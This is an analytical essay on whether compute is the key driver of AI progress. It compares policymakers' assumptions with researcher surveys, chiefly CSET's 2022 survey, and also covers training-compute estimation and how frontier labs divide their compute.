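# What policymakers assume and what researchers report about compute as the key to AI progress

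## Compute and the three questions asked about it

Compute is the computing power that people use to build, study and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Over the past several years it has become a major focus of AI policy. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, several governments pay for computing centers that academics can use, and some laws impose requirements on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. These policies rest, to differing degrees, on the belief that the supply of compute largely determines how fast AI advances. But the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, drawing partly on a 2022 survey of more than 400 AI researchers, concluded that talent is probably a bigger constraint than compute for most of the field's researchers. Policymakers and researchers are often answering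 different questions, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the belief behind the policies.

### Counting operations

Policy documents tend to use the word "compute" for equipment. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses it to mean the chips, data centers and other infrastructure behind advanced AI (CNAS, 2025). Engineers more often mean the calculations themselves, which they count in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, while the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses.

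A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out what this costs. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as many operations, so 4 FLOP more. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

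training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 300 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is a realistic amount, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

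The same run can also be measured in chip-hours. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-center chip, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. According to *Estimation*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, large runs reach only 30 to 50% of the peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. At 40%, the example needs about 25 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 15 weeks. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $50 million.

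The rule is still used, for instance in the textbook treatment in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), but it is rough. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are used for any given token, so only those should be counted. Companies also often keep one or both of the numbers the rule requires secret. Where Epoch AI has to guess at basic facts such as the length of a run, it treats its estimate as accurate only to within a factor of about 31 in either direction.

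### Where a laboratory's compute goes

The calculation above covers one training run, normally the final one that produces the model a company releases. Before that run, the company uses research compute to test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data and train models that it never releases. After release, the model answers customers' requests, which engineers call inference. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but a popular model produces a great many.

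Final runs account for a small part of the compute used in development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of final runs with total research and development spending on compute at three companies. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the much smaller Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Three companies is also a small sample. A model can have a smaller final run than its predecessor and still take more compute to develop. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5, but its total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

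Estimates of the share of compute used to serve customers vary widely. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) states that most AI compute goes to inference, and cites an estimate of 90% from Amazon's cloud business. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Both can be right, because companies that build frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of their time) are unusual users of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five of these companies with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Outsiders rarely see how a frontier company divides its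 compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making that division public.

"A lab's compute" can mean a single training run, a research budget or a whole fleet of chips, and a policy aimed at one of these may have little effect on the others.

### The other inputs, and why compute got the attention

Compute is useless without algorithms to run and data for them to learn from. Buchanan explained this to policymakers in CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He calls data, algorithms and computing power the "AI triad." Sastry and colleagues add human capital, or talent, meaning the people who devise the algorithms, prepare the data and keep thousands of chips working together.

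The contributions of compute and algorithms are hard to separate. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. But researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which use compute. Anyone who credits an advance to "algorithms" or to "compute" has to decide which category should include the compute used to find the algorithm.

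Compute came to look decisive largely because of scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of very different sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts unseen text. They found that if the developer divides compute well between model size and data, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore lowers loss by about 11%, and a thousand times lowers it by about 29%. These gains are small, but people were impressed by how regular the trend was. It held over many orders of magnitude, and changes to the model's shape, such as the number of layers, made little difference. A company could therefore estimate what a much larger run would achieve before paying for it. The finding also fitted an earlier essay, "The Bitter Lesson", in which the AI pioneer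 Rich Sutton argued that simple methods with a lot of compute had repeatedly beaten systems built around researchers' own knowledge.

The best evidence that compute isn't all that matters comes from the scaling literature itself, which shows that performance also depends on how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and to use only 1.8 times as much text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by a little over three times each. They then tested this at full scale by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as an existing one, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had learned from 300 billion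 tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

Scaling laws also call for caution because their slopes vary with the experimental setup. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. Another reason for caution is that loss is not the same as usefulness. Sastry and colleagues point out that a model's ability on a particular task can jump suddenly while its loss falls smoothly.

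Compute also appeals to governments because chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make them governable. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. Their capacity is quantifiable, and few companies make them. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95%. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of leading-edge logic chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Ideas have none of these properties. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

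These four properties don't depend on how much compute contributes to progress. For example, chips would be just as easy to count if they contributed very little.

### Three questions inside one

In Foreign Affairs' *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, the complaint was that policy discussions neglected compute and treated it as a boring commodity. By May 2023 CSET was describing a "predominant narrative" in which compute was the key bottleneck for AI and a convenient lever for policymakers. CSET's own view was that compute "isn't the all-purpose lever that many policymakers wish it were." It gave three reasons: talent was probably a bigger constraint for most researchers, the largest models' demand for compute was growing more slowly, and many AI applications run in settings that compute policies don't affect. Each of these reasons answers a different question:

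- Does compute limit a typical researcher's project?
- Does compute drive the capabilities of frontier models?
- Can a government usefully control compute?

The project question is about binding constraints. An input is binding if its shortage holds the work back, so that more of the other inputs would help little. Researchers are well placed to answer this question because they know what they are waiting for. Their answers can easily differ between a group that trains large models and a group that studies small ones, and what is "typical" depends on who counts as an AI researcher.

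The frontier question concerns a handful of companies, and CSET underestimated how much compute they would buy. Its report *AI and Compute* argued that the growth in compute could not last much longer, because of cost, chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors. It advised governments to put talent ahead of outspending rivals on computing power. OpenAI's total compute then grew about fourfold a year through 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. This error doesn't make CSET wrong about the project question, which concerns people outside those companies.

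Heavy spending on compute does not answer the frontier question by itself either. IAPS argues that compute is the most important input to AI, and notes that OpenAI reportedly spends nearly ten times as much on it as on salaries. This is good evidence that OpenAI finds more compute worth having, but weaker evidence about how much of the progress came from compute, because an inexpensive input can also matter a great deal. The Chinchilla result, for example, needed a few good researchers and many small training runs.

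Even if compute does drive the frontier, the control question also depends on whether a government can keep chips from the people it wants to restrain, or get them to the people it wants to help, and whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Sastry and colleagues, who favor using compute as a policy tool, list several ways this could fail: better algorithms and hardware can reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, some dangerous models need little to begin with, and controls encourage evasion. Research compute makes control harder still, because restricting chips doesn't stop competitors from learning which experiments succeeded. Denain and Wu observe that if most of the spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

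In an invented example, a researcher and an official disagree about the importance of compute because they are answering different questions. The researcher, who works at a university, studies why language models misread doctors' notes. Her largest job is to train a model of 1 billion parameters on 2 billion tokens, which by the 6 × rule takes 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or under nine hours on one H100. She has eight H100s, but she lacks a second engineer and doctors willing to label notes. When asked in a survey what limits her work, she answers "people and data." The official works in a trade ministry and is deciding whether to license the sale of 10,000 H100s to a foreign company that wants to build a frontier model. The company could use them to complete the run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP described earlier in 15 weeks, while the same run would take about 360 years on the researcher's eight chips, so the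 official tells a parliamentary committee that compute is decisive.

The two statements are compatible, although they look like a dispute between science and government. The researcher would surely agree that nobody can train a frontier model on eight chips, and the official has no reason to doubt that the researcher needs doctors more than hardware.

Officials and researchers disagree about compute only if they give incompatible answers to the same question, about the same people and the same size of change. They would disagree if the official also wanted to give free chips to every university group, expecting most of them to speed up, while most of the groups said they would make little use of the chips. They would also disagree if the official forecast that a leading laboratory with half its chips would advance at half the speed, while the laboratory's own researchers expected it to keep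 most of its pace. Either disagreement would show that somebody was wrong, but finding out who requires evidence about what happens when compute changes. Researchers are not automatically the better judges. For example, a customs investigator probably knows more about smuggling than most of them do.

Officials' policies are also an unreliable guide to their beliefs. An official who writes a rule about chips may think compute matters more than anything else, or may think talent matters more but have chosen chips because an inspector can count them.

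## The 2022 survey that asked AI researchers whether compute holds them back

In the summer of 2022, CSET ran the survey that is the main basis for its claim that a lack of talent holds back more AI researchers than a lack of compute. Micah Musser and four colleagues published the results in April 2023 as a CSET report, *The Main Resource is the Human*, and a conference paper followed in 2024. The survey is decent evidence that most published US researchers at the time would have preferred more people to more chips, but weak evidence about the companies that build frontier models, because it probably reached few of their staff. Its least informative figure is also its most striking one, that 90% of researchers rated talent as very or extremely important.

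### The people who answered

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita et al., 2024) describes how CSET built its sampling frame, the list of people it could invite to take the survey. CSET started with people who had published in any of 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and found email addresses for 27,172 who had a US affiliation when their paper came out. Academics dominated this list, so CSET used LinkedIn to add AI engineers at any US firm and technical staff at 46 AI startups. It drew about 5,000 of these profiles at random and found email addresses for 3,894.

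Most of the invitations went out in June 2022, about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A screening question removed anyone who did not work on AI systems at least some of the time. The rest were given 30 to 35 multiple-choice questions and one open-ended question. The survey took a median of eight minutes. CSET received and analyzed 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Of the people who finished, 274 (67%) worked in academia, 120 (29%) in industry and 14 (3%) in government.

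Gelles and colleagues do not state a response rate. If CSET wrote to everyone on both lists, it got 533 responses from 31,066 people, a very low response rate of about 1.7%. Musser had heard complaints about the low rate a couple of times before he responded to them at a CSET webinar in May 2023. He said that CSET had taken many addresses from published papers and knew that nobody checked some of them. He thought the number of responses mattered much more than the rate, and believed this was the second-largest survey of AI researchers ever conducted.

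With 410 answers, chance differences in who replies will rarely shift a percentage by more than about five points, and most of the important gaps in the results are much larger. But more replies would not correct for bias. If people who care little about compute were more likely to reply, 5,000 replies would be as misleading as 500. Dead email addresses don't fully explain the low response rate either, since it would still be just 3.4% if half the addresses were dead. University addresses also tend to stop working when their owners leave, often for a company, so the people CSET failed to reach were probably not a random subset.

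A similar survey suggests the likely direction of the bias. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) invited everyone who had published at two large machine learning conferences in 2018, then compared the people who replied with those who didn't. Those who replied were more often academics and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it. If the same happened to CSET, its sample underrepresents prominent researchers and company staff, who may well use more compute than average. Musser told the webinar that the academic respondents came in roughly equal numbers from top-50 universities, universities ranked 51 to 200 and lower-ranked ones. In the conference paper, though, that breakdown covers everyone CSET invited as well as those who answered, so it mostly describes the sampling frame.

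CSET's core results stayed the same when it added 47 extra responses, which it had collected by passing the survey around professional networks. It also redrew its figures using only the complete responses. These checks can detect a result that depends on a few odd questionnaires, but they can't show what the other 98% of the sampling frame thinks. Outsiders can inspect the code and the questionnaire, but not the individual answers, which CSET's ethics approval did not allow it to release.

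### What respondents wanted for their own projects

CSET asked respondents to think of the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field and to rate how important several factors had been to its success. 90% rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" very or extremely important, compared with 52% for "large amounts of compute" and 51% for "unique data."

The gap is very large, but the question made some gap almost certain, because few researchers will say that their best work took no particular skill. The wording also set a stricter standard for the other two factors, since the compute had to be large and the data unique, while any talent or skill would count. A researcher whose project depended on a modest number of chips had no good way to report that.

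A more basic problem is that a resource can be important without being scarce. A team can consider compute vital and already have plenty of it, or consider talent vital because its members are talented. To learn what holds researchers back, CSET therefore had to ask what they lacked.

Survey respondents also imagined that the budget for their current or most recent project had doubled, and chose what they would spend the extra money on first. About 52% would hire people, about a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. This question comes closer to identifying a binding constraint because it concerns what a project needs next.

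The 52% combines two answers, "hiring researchers" and "hiring more programmers or engineers," whereas compute had only one. Combining them is reasonable for comparing people with machines, but survey respondents tend to spread their choices over the options they see, so a category with two options has an advantage. At least one of the two hiring answers must have received 26% or more, so it beat compute on its own. The combined lead over compute was more than thirty points, but the lead for that single answer could have been as small as about six.

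Two of the survey report's five authors had also written *AI and Compute*, the January 2022 CSET report that recommended putting talent first, which could make a skeptic suspicious of the pooling. There is little sign that they steered the result. In an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita say that they had expected researchers to put compute above everything else and were quite surprised when many did not.

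The budget question is also weak because many respondents don't pay for compute. Among the academics, 82% used machines on their own institution's premises and 46% used nothing else. Someone whose university runs a free cluster may never think of buying compute with a grant, even if the queue for the cluster is long.

People are often bad at predicting what they would do with imaginary money, so it is useful that CSET also asked about past behavior. Respondents reported how often, over the past two years, they had rejected, revised or abandoned a project because they lacked compute, data or available researchers. They had rejected and abandoned projects for lack of data or researchers more often than for lack of compute, and the differences were statistically significant. Lack of data was also the most common reason for revising projects, but there was no significant difference between compute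 and researchers. Gelles and colleagues conclude that talent and data limits force changes of plan more often than compute limits do, though for talent this holds only for rejected and abandoned projects.

Compute shortages were still very common. About 76% of respondents had revised a project at least "sometimes" because of one, although 43% had never rejected a project for that reason. This is probably because a team short of chips can train a smaller model or make fewer comparisons and still produce a paper, while a team with no data, or with nobody to do the work, may have no project at all. But one respondent complained that reviewers often reject papers for having limited experiments, "which were in fact limited because of a lack of compute."

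Another behavioral question, asked a year earlier, gave a similar result. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) asked 312 language-processing researchers whether a lack of compute had prevented them from running important experiments in the past year, and 57.4% said yes. A researcher could say yes and still tell CSET that they would hire first. This is consistent with CSET's summary, which describes researchers only as "not primarily or exclusively" constrained by compute. Shortening that to "compute is not a constraint" would contradict most of the respondents.

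### What respondents thought drives the field

CSET also asked about AI as a whole. Respondents said how strongly they agreed that each of five factors had driven progress over the past decade, and that each would drive it over the next.

| Factor | Strongly agreed it drove the past decade | Strongly agreed it will drive the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
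| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Only the fall for compute and the rise for algorithms were statistically significant. The percentages exclude respondents who merely agreed, so the 40% does not mean that the other 60% expected compute to stop mattering.

Respondents rated each factor separately and could strongly agree with all five. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin missed this in its summary of the CSET report, which described the question as asking which factor was most important and said 59% thought computing power had "primarily" driven progress. The figures for the past decade add up to 202%, which would be impossible if each person had picked one factor. The misreading exaggerates respondents' focus on compute, because someone who strongly agreed about compute may have felt just as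 strongly about data.

In a passage that Gilbert + Tobin quotes, the CSET report warns that the forecast of algorithms overtaking compute could be "a reflection of the researchers' own interests," because researchers find progress through sheer computing power less interesting than progress that needs their creativity. Rich Sutton's *Bitter Lesson* describes an earlier example from computer chess. Many researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs were dismayed when a computer used massive search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. They said that brute force might have won this time but was not a general strategy.

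Some respondents may have had a more practical reason, which is that they expected growth in compute to run out. Musser told the webinar that if the trend up to early 2022 had continued, training a single model would have cost as much as US GDP by 2026. Growth fell short of that trend, although frontier companies kept adding compute quickly. Whatever their reasons, the 53% for algorithms is a prediction by people with a professional stake in it, and it is much weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

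The same answers are a problem for people, including Musser, who cite the survey in favor of policies to increase the supply of researchers. In *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, published in The Hill, he wrote that the biggest constraint on many AI researchers was access to talent, and proposed higher caps on skilled immigration. But "more researchers in the field" scored below compute for both decades. Its score for the next decade was the lowest of all, though Musser mistakenly said at the webinar that compute's was.

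His proposal could still be a good one, because better algorithms come from talented people and respondents put algorithms first for the next decade. The answers suggest that the same people ranked compute differently for their own projects than for the field. For their own project, most would hire someone before buying chips. When they looked back at what had moved AI forward, they put compute first and headcount near the bottom. Many of CSET's respondents would have agreed with an official who believed that compute had driven the advances of the 2010s.

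### Equal hours on unequal chips

CSET asked respondents about their most compute-intensive project of the past five years. Academics reported spending significantly less money than industry researchers but using about the same number of GPU-hours (hours of computing on graphics processing units, the chips that most AI research runs on). This seemed to contradict a common worry about a "compute divide" between companies that can afford huge numbers of chips and universities that can't.

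Gelles and colleagues think GPU-hours are a better measure than cost. More respondents could answer in GPU-hours (332) than in cost (261). Academics who use a university cluster may report a cost of zero, and cloud companies often give universities a discount. These are good reasons to distrust the dollar figures, but GPU-hours don't account for how fast a chip is. Ten thousand hours on one chip may provide three times as much compute as the same hours on another, and CSET's question would record the two as equal. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have been using cheaper and slower GPUs.

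People who run research computing centers faced the same problem at the time. At PEARC (2022), a research computing conference, specialists argued that treating all GPUs as equal no longer reflected how much computing each one did. A later survey of academics, *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), partly avoided the problem by asking separately about desktop, workstation and data-center GPUs.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Teams with industry authors reported set-ups on average five times as powerful as those of academic teams, and about 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. These differences make it hard to believe that equal hours meant equal compute. They do not directly refute CSET, because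 a set-up's extra power can come from more chips as well as better ones, and peak power is different from hours of use.

A few very rich teams can pull up averages like this one. Among the 229 people who told Lee and colleagues how many GPUs they could use, 15 had access to about 86% of the total. Apart from outliers like these, Lee and colleagues found no evidence that industry had significantly more than academia. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. Academic and industry papers mostly used comparable resources, but industry dominated at the top end. The number of GPUs had no consistent relationship with how many papers an institution produced, but operations per second, which also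 depend on chip quality, had a clearer one, especially for companies.

CSET was probably right that typical academic and industry researchers used broadly similar amounts of hardware, although it did not measure differences in chip quality. There could still be an enormous gap between universities and a handful of companies. Musser made this distinction at the webinar and pointed out that a general divide between academia and industry might call for different policies than a few very rich companies would.

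All such figures are rough. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' survey answers and found that 46% reported using more GPUs than the paper mentioned, while 15% reported fewer. Some explained that they had run experiments they left out of the paper. CSET's respondents had to recall the hours for projects up to five years old.

### The heaviest users

Respondents who already used the most compute were more concerned than others about having enough for future research, more likely to have changed their plans for lack of it, and more likely to make it their first spending priority. Academics whose compute use was near the top of the range were the most concerned.

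Musser described two possible explanations. The first is limited access, where everybody would like to do compute-intensive work but most people can't get the chips. The second is self-selection, where researchers settle into areas where extra compute helps a lot or into areas where it helps little. He thought the pattern of worry favored self-selection, because if access were the problem, the people with the least compute would be the most frustrated. If he is right, the heaviest users may take most of the compute that a government offers to everyone.

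Musser also used the pattern to explain why officials hear so much about compute. The academics with the most compute probably work at elite universities and have better connections in Washington, so officials hear from an unusual group. He called this speculative. He also had a more cynical explanation. When policy staff asked him to sum up the survey in a sentence, he told them that talent, especially immigration, deserved more attention, and some replied that they couldn't tell their boss that. If they meant it, their offices focused on compute more because of political risk than because of what they believed drives AI.

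Even the heaviest users in the survey used little compute by the standards of frontier companies. So few respondents were at the top of the range that CSET merged its two highest categories, 50,001 to 500,000 GPU-hours and more than 500,000. The frontier training run described earlier took about 25 million GPU-hours. Only 120 respondents worked in industry, across every kind of company, and Gelles and colleagues say that their samples of heavy users, language-model researchers and startup employees were too small for strong conclusions.

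CSET agreed with policymakers that compute limits progress at the frontier. Its report concludes that progress toward more general models "is presently constrained by compute," but that this affects only a small minority of researchers. CSET's disagreement with the compute-first view was therefore largely about whose work policy should serve.

Tim Hwang, who moderated the webinar, pressed Musser on this point. He said that perhaps most AI research needs little compute, but language models were the biggest breakthrough of recent years, and anyone concerned with national advantage should concentrate on them. Musser questioned how much strategic value language models had, and whether China's government considered them equally important. He also argued that governments don't normally pick winners in basic research, but fund many lines of work and let industry scale up whatever succeeds. That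 principle is reasonable for a science agency, but it offers little help to an official whose job is to worry about the most powerful systems.

Musser's other argument, that charts of soaring compute mostly depict language models while most researchers work on something else, has quickly become outdated. Hao and colleagues found that foundation models were the subject of 2% of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 and 35% in 2024. Yet the typical project did not use much more compute. Most still used one to eight GPUs, because most researchers were testing or adapting models that someone else had trained. Only 13% of the foundation-model papers were about pre-training, the expensive first stage. So a survey today would reach many more people who work on language models, but most of them might still say they could manage with a few chips.

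### Researchers who have learned to do without

None of CSET's questions could clearly distinguish researchers who don't need more compute from those who gave up years ago on work that requires it. Gelles and Kinoshita think many researchers are in the second group. They told AIhub that academics with little compute "have already figured out how to work without it," by choosing fields and projects that require less. One survey respondent said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things," and added that there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects.

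Academics were significantly more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over the previous two years. But they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their contributions over the next ten. If they expect to work around the shortage, that would explain why they see it getting worse without being more worried.

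Besiroglu and colleagues found signs of the same steering in publication records. Between 2012 and 2021, in the 25 largest areas of machine learning, a 10% rise in compute-related words in abstracts went with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers written by academics alone. In language modeling the fall was 2.8%. Academics also turned to studying models that companies had trained and released. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. The fall in the academic share is not conclusive, since it would also happen if companies published more while academics carried on as before.

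Asking about rejected projects does not solve the problem, because people can only reject projects they have considered. The university researcher in the earlier example, who studies how language models misread doctors' notes, said that people and data limited her work. If she chose that topic as a student because her department could not afford to train large models, her answer would be honest, but compute would still have shaped her career more than any other factor on the questionnaire.

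Some academics who found the shortage of compute unbearable may have left for companies, and a survey of those who remain will undercount them. CSET did ask the remaining academics about reasons for moving to industry. According to Gilbert + Tobin, 35% named better computing resources as a significant factor and 70% named better pay.

Adaptation should affect the other inputs too. Researchers who lack data can choose topics that need little of it, and a professor with two students will not plan a project for ten. If people adapt equally to every shortage, talent and data still rank above compute. Adaptation undermines the ranking only if compute is easier to plan around, which it may be. A research group knows in advance how many GPUs it has, whereas a new hire can back out and a dataset can prove useless halfway through a project. Unexpected shortages will lead to abandoned projects more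 often, even if predictable ones do more to determine what researchers attempt. CSET's data can't show whether this affected the ranking.

Adapting to limited compute can also have benefits. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) observes that academics have often responded creatively to a lack of resources, and have developed ideas that others later applied at larger scale. Giving researchers more compute may change their work without always improving it.

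The survey is therefore more useful for judging policies that would change access to compute moderately than those that would change it greatly. It is a fairly good guide to what researchers with settled topics would have done with a moderately larger budget in 2022, but a poor one to what the field would look like if compute had been abundant for a decade. Gelles and Kinoshita say that more compute might benefit the next set of researchers, or let people solve problems that are now out of reach. To find out, someone would have to ask researchers what they would attempt with ten or a hundred times as much compute, or give it to some of them and see what they did.

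## Other surveys of researchers and why their answers differ

CSET did not ask researchers what would happen if compute were abundant. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports that about half of the conference-goers surveyed on a similar question in the summer of 2018 said that unlimited compute for every researcher would at least double the rate of AI progress. Other surveys seem to conflict with this result. In a 2022 survey, only 17% of language-processing researchers agreed that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve their field's important problems. In a 2025 survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

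One person could hold all three views. Most researchers in these surveys seem to think that compute matters a great deal but is not enough by itself. The question largely determines which part of that opinion a survey records.

### More compute, and less

Gruetzemacher and his colleagues approached people at random at three conferences, collected 406 email addresses and got 164 complete responses. Forty-five of the respondents came from a conference on human-level AI, whose attendees expected advanced AI sooner than those at the other two conferences did. Of all respondents, 51.2% said that unlimited compute for all researchers would speed up progress by 100% or more. With so few respondents, chance alone could move that figure by about eight percentage points in either direction.

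Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat the answers as a general consensus that compute helps. That is a fair reading, but the answers also support some scepticism, since nearly half of the respondents thought that even an infinite supply of compute would not double the pace of progress.

The same respondents saw a chart in which the compute used to train landmark AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months for six years. Their combined forecast gave the trend a better than 75% chance of lasting another ten years. At that rate, compute would grow about elevenfold a year, compared with about fourfold for OpenAI's total compute, and would double 34 times in ten years, an increase of about 20 billion times. Few respondents can have done this calculation, and "unlimited" compute is even harder to picture.

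AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked the opposite question in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Machine learning researchers estimated how much less progress there would have been over the past decade with less of a given input. Each researcher considered three of five inputs, so each question got only 59 to 71 answers.

| Input | Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
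|---|---|---|
| Cost of computing hardware | Fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress | 50% |
| Training data | Half as much effort on datasets | 40% |
| Funding | Half as much | 40% |
| Researcher effort | Half as much | 30% |

Compute seems to beat researchers easily here, but the two questions removed different amounts. Respondents lost half of the researchers, while by the end of the decade a dollar bought only a quarter as much compute. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of compute times researchers:

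speed of progress ∝ √(compute × researchers)

The two inputs then matter equally. Halving the researchers slows progress by 29%, and quartering the compute slows it by 50%. The survey medians were 30% and 50%, so a respondent who thought the inputs were equally important could have given the same answers that seem to show compute matters more.

The price gap opens gradually, and a respondent who noticed this would get a loss of only 28% over the whole decade from the formula. But the question's worked example used the final fourfold gap and gave 75% as a possible answer, compared with 50% in the example for researchers. People's estimates tend to move towards numbers they have just read, which would also have pushed the compute answer up.

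Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the exercise in the fall of 2023 with a much larger group. They wrote to everyone they could find who had published at six leading venues the year before, and 2,778 people, or 15%, responded. Respondents again rated slower falls in the cost of computing as the most damaging change. Researcher effort and algorithms came last, although algorithms had tied for first in 2016. All five inputs seemed to matter substantially, and Grace and her colleagues argue that this "cuts against a common narrative" in which cheap computing is the dominant driver.

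The evenness of the results is weaker evidence than it looks. Grace and colleagues received suspiciously many answers of 0% and 100% for every input, and think some respondents misunderstood the question. If so, their answers would have made the inputs look more alike than respondents thought they were.

Neither edition included a question about the amount of compute, only about its price. The 20-fold price fall in the 2016 question equals about 35% more compute per dollar each year, far too little to explain the fourfold annual growth in compute at OpenAI. Most of that growth must have come from higher spending, which respondents would have had to count under "funding."

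Hao and colleagues, at MIT and several other universities, examined whether projects with more compute did better, rather than asking researchers hypothetical questions. They analyzed 6,517 papers on foundation models and asked 229 authors which hardware they had used, not whether they felt held back by it. The median accepted paper used four GPUs and had five authors. The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations, while operations per second correlated more strongly. At the one conference that publishes its rejections, rejected papers used less compute on average, but the distributions for accepted and rejected papers were very similar.

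Hao and colleagues write in their discussion that adding GPUs does not inherently lead to more impact, but in their conclusion they write that access to more GPU power makes publication at top venues more likely. Both could be true, because institutions with many chips also tend to have famous researchers and good students. The correlations are also rough, because only about 17% of the papers stated how many GPUs they used.

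### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, to give their own opinions and predict everyone else's. The survey ran in May and June 2022, overlapping with CSET's. Of the 480 people who completed it, they analyzed responses from the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all researchers who met that standard.

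The sample leans towards American academics. Of the respondents, 73% worked in academia and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association. More than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter.

Respondents answered a series of statements with "agree," "weakly agree," "weakly disagree" or "disagree." There was no neutral option, though they could say that a question was ill-posed or that they didn't know enough. They then predicted what share of the target group would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. Social scientists call these beliefs about other people's beliefs second-order beliefs.

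Only 17% of respondents agreed that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques will be sufficient" to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP, given the compute and data that could exist this century. On average, respondents predicted that 47% would agree, the largest gap between predicted and actual agreement in the survey. They also predicted that 58% would agree that the field focused too much on scaling up models, but 72% did. In both cases, researchers overestimated their colleagues' enthusiasm for scale.

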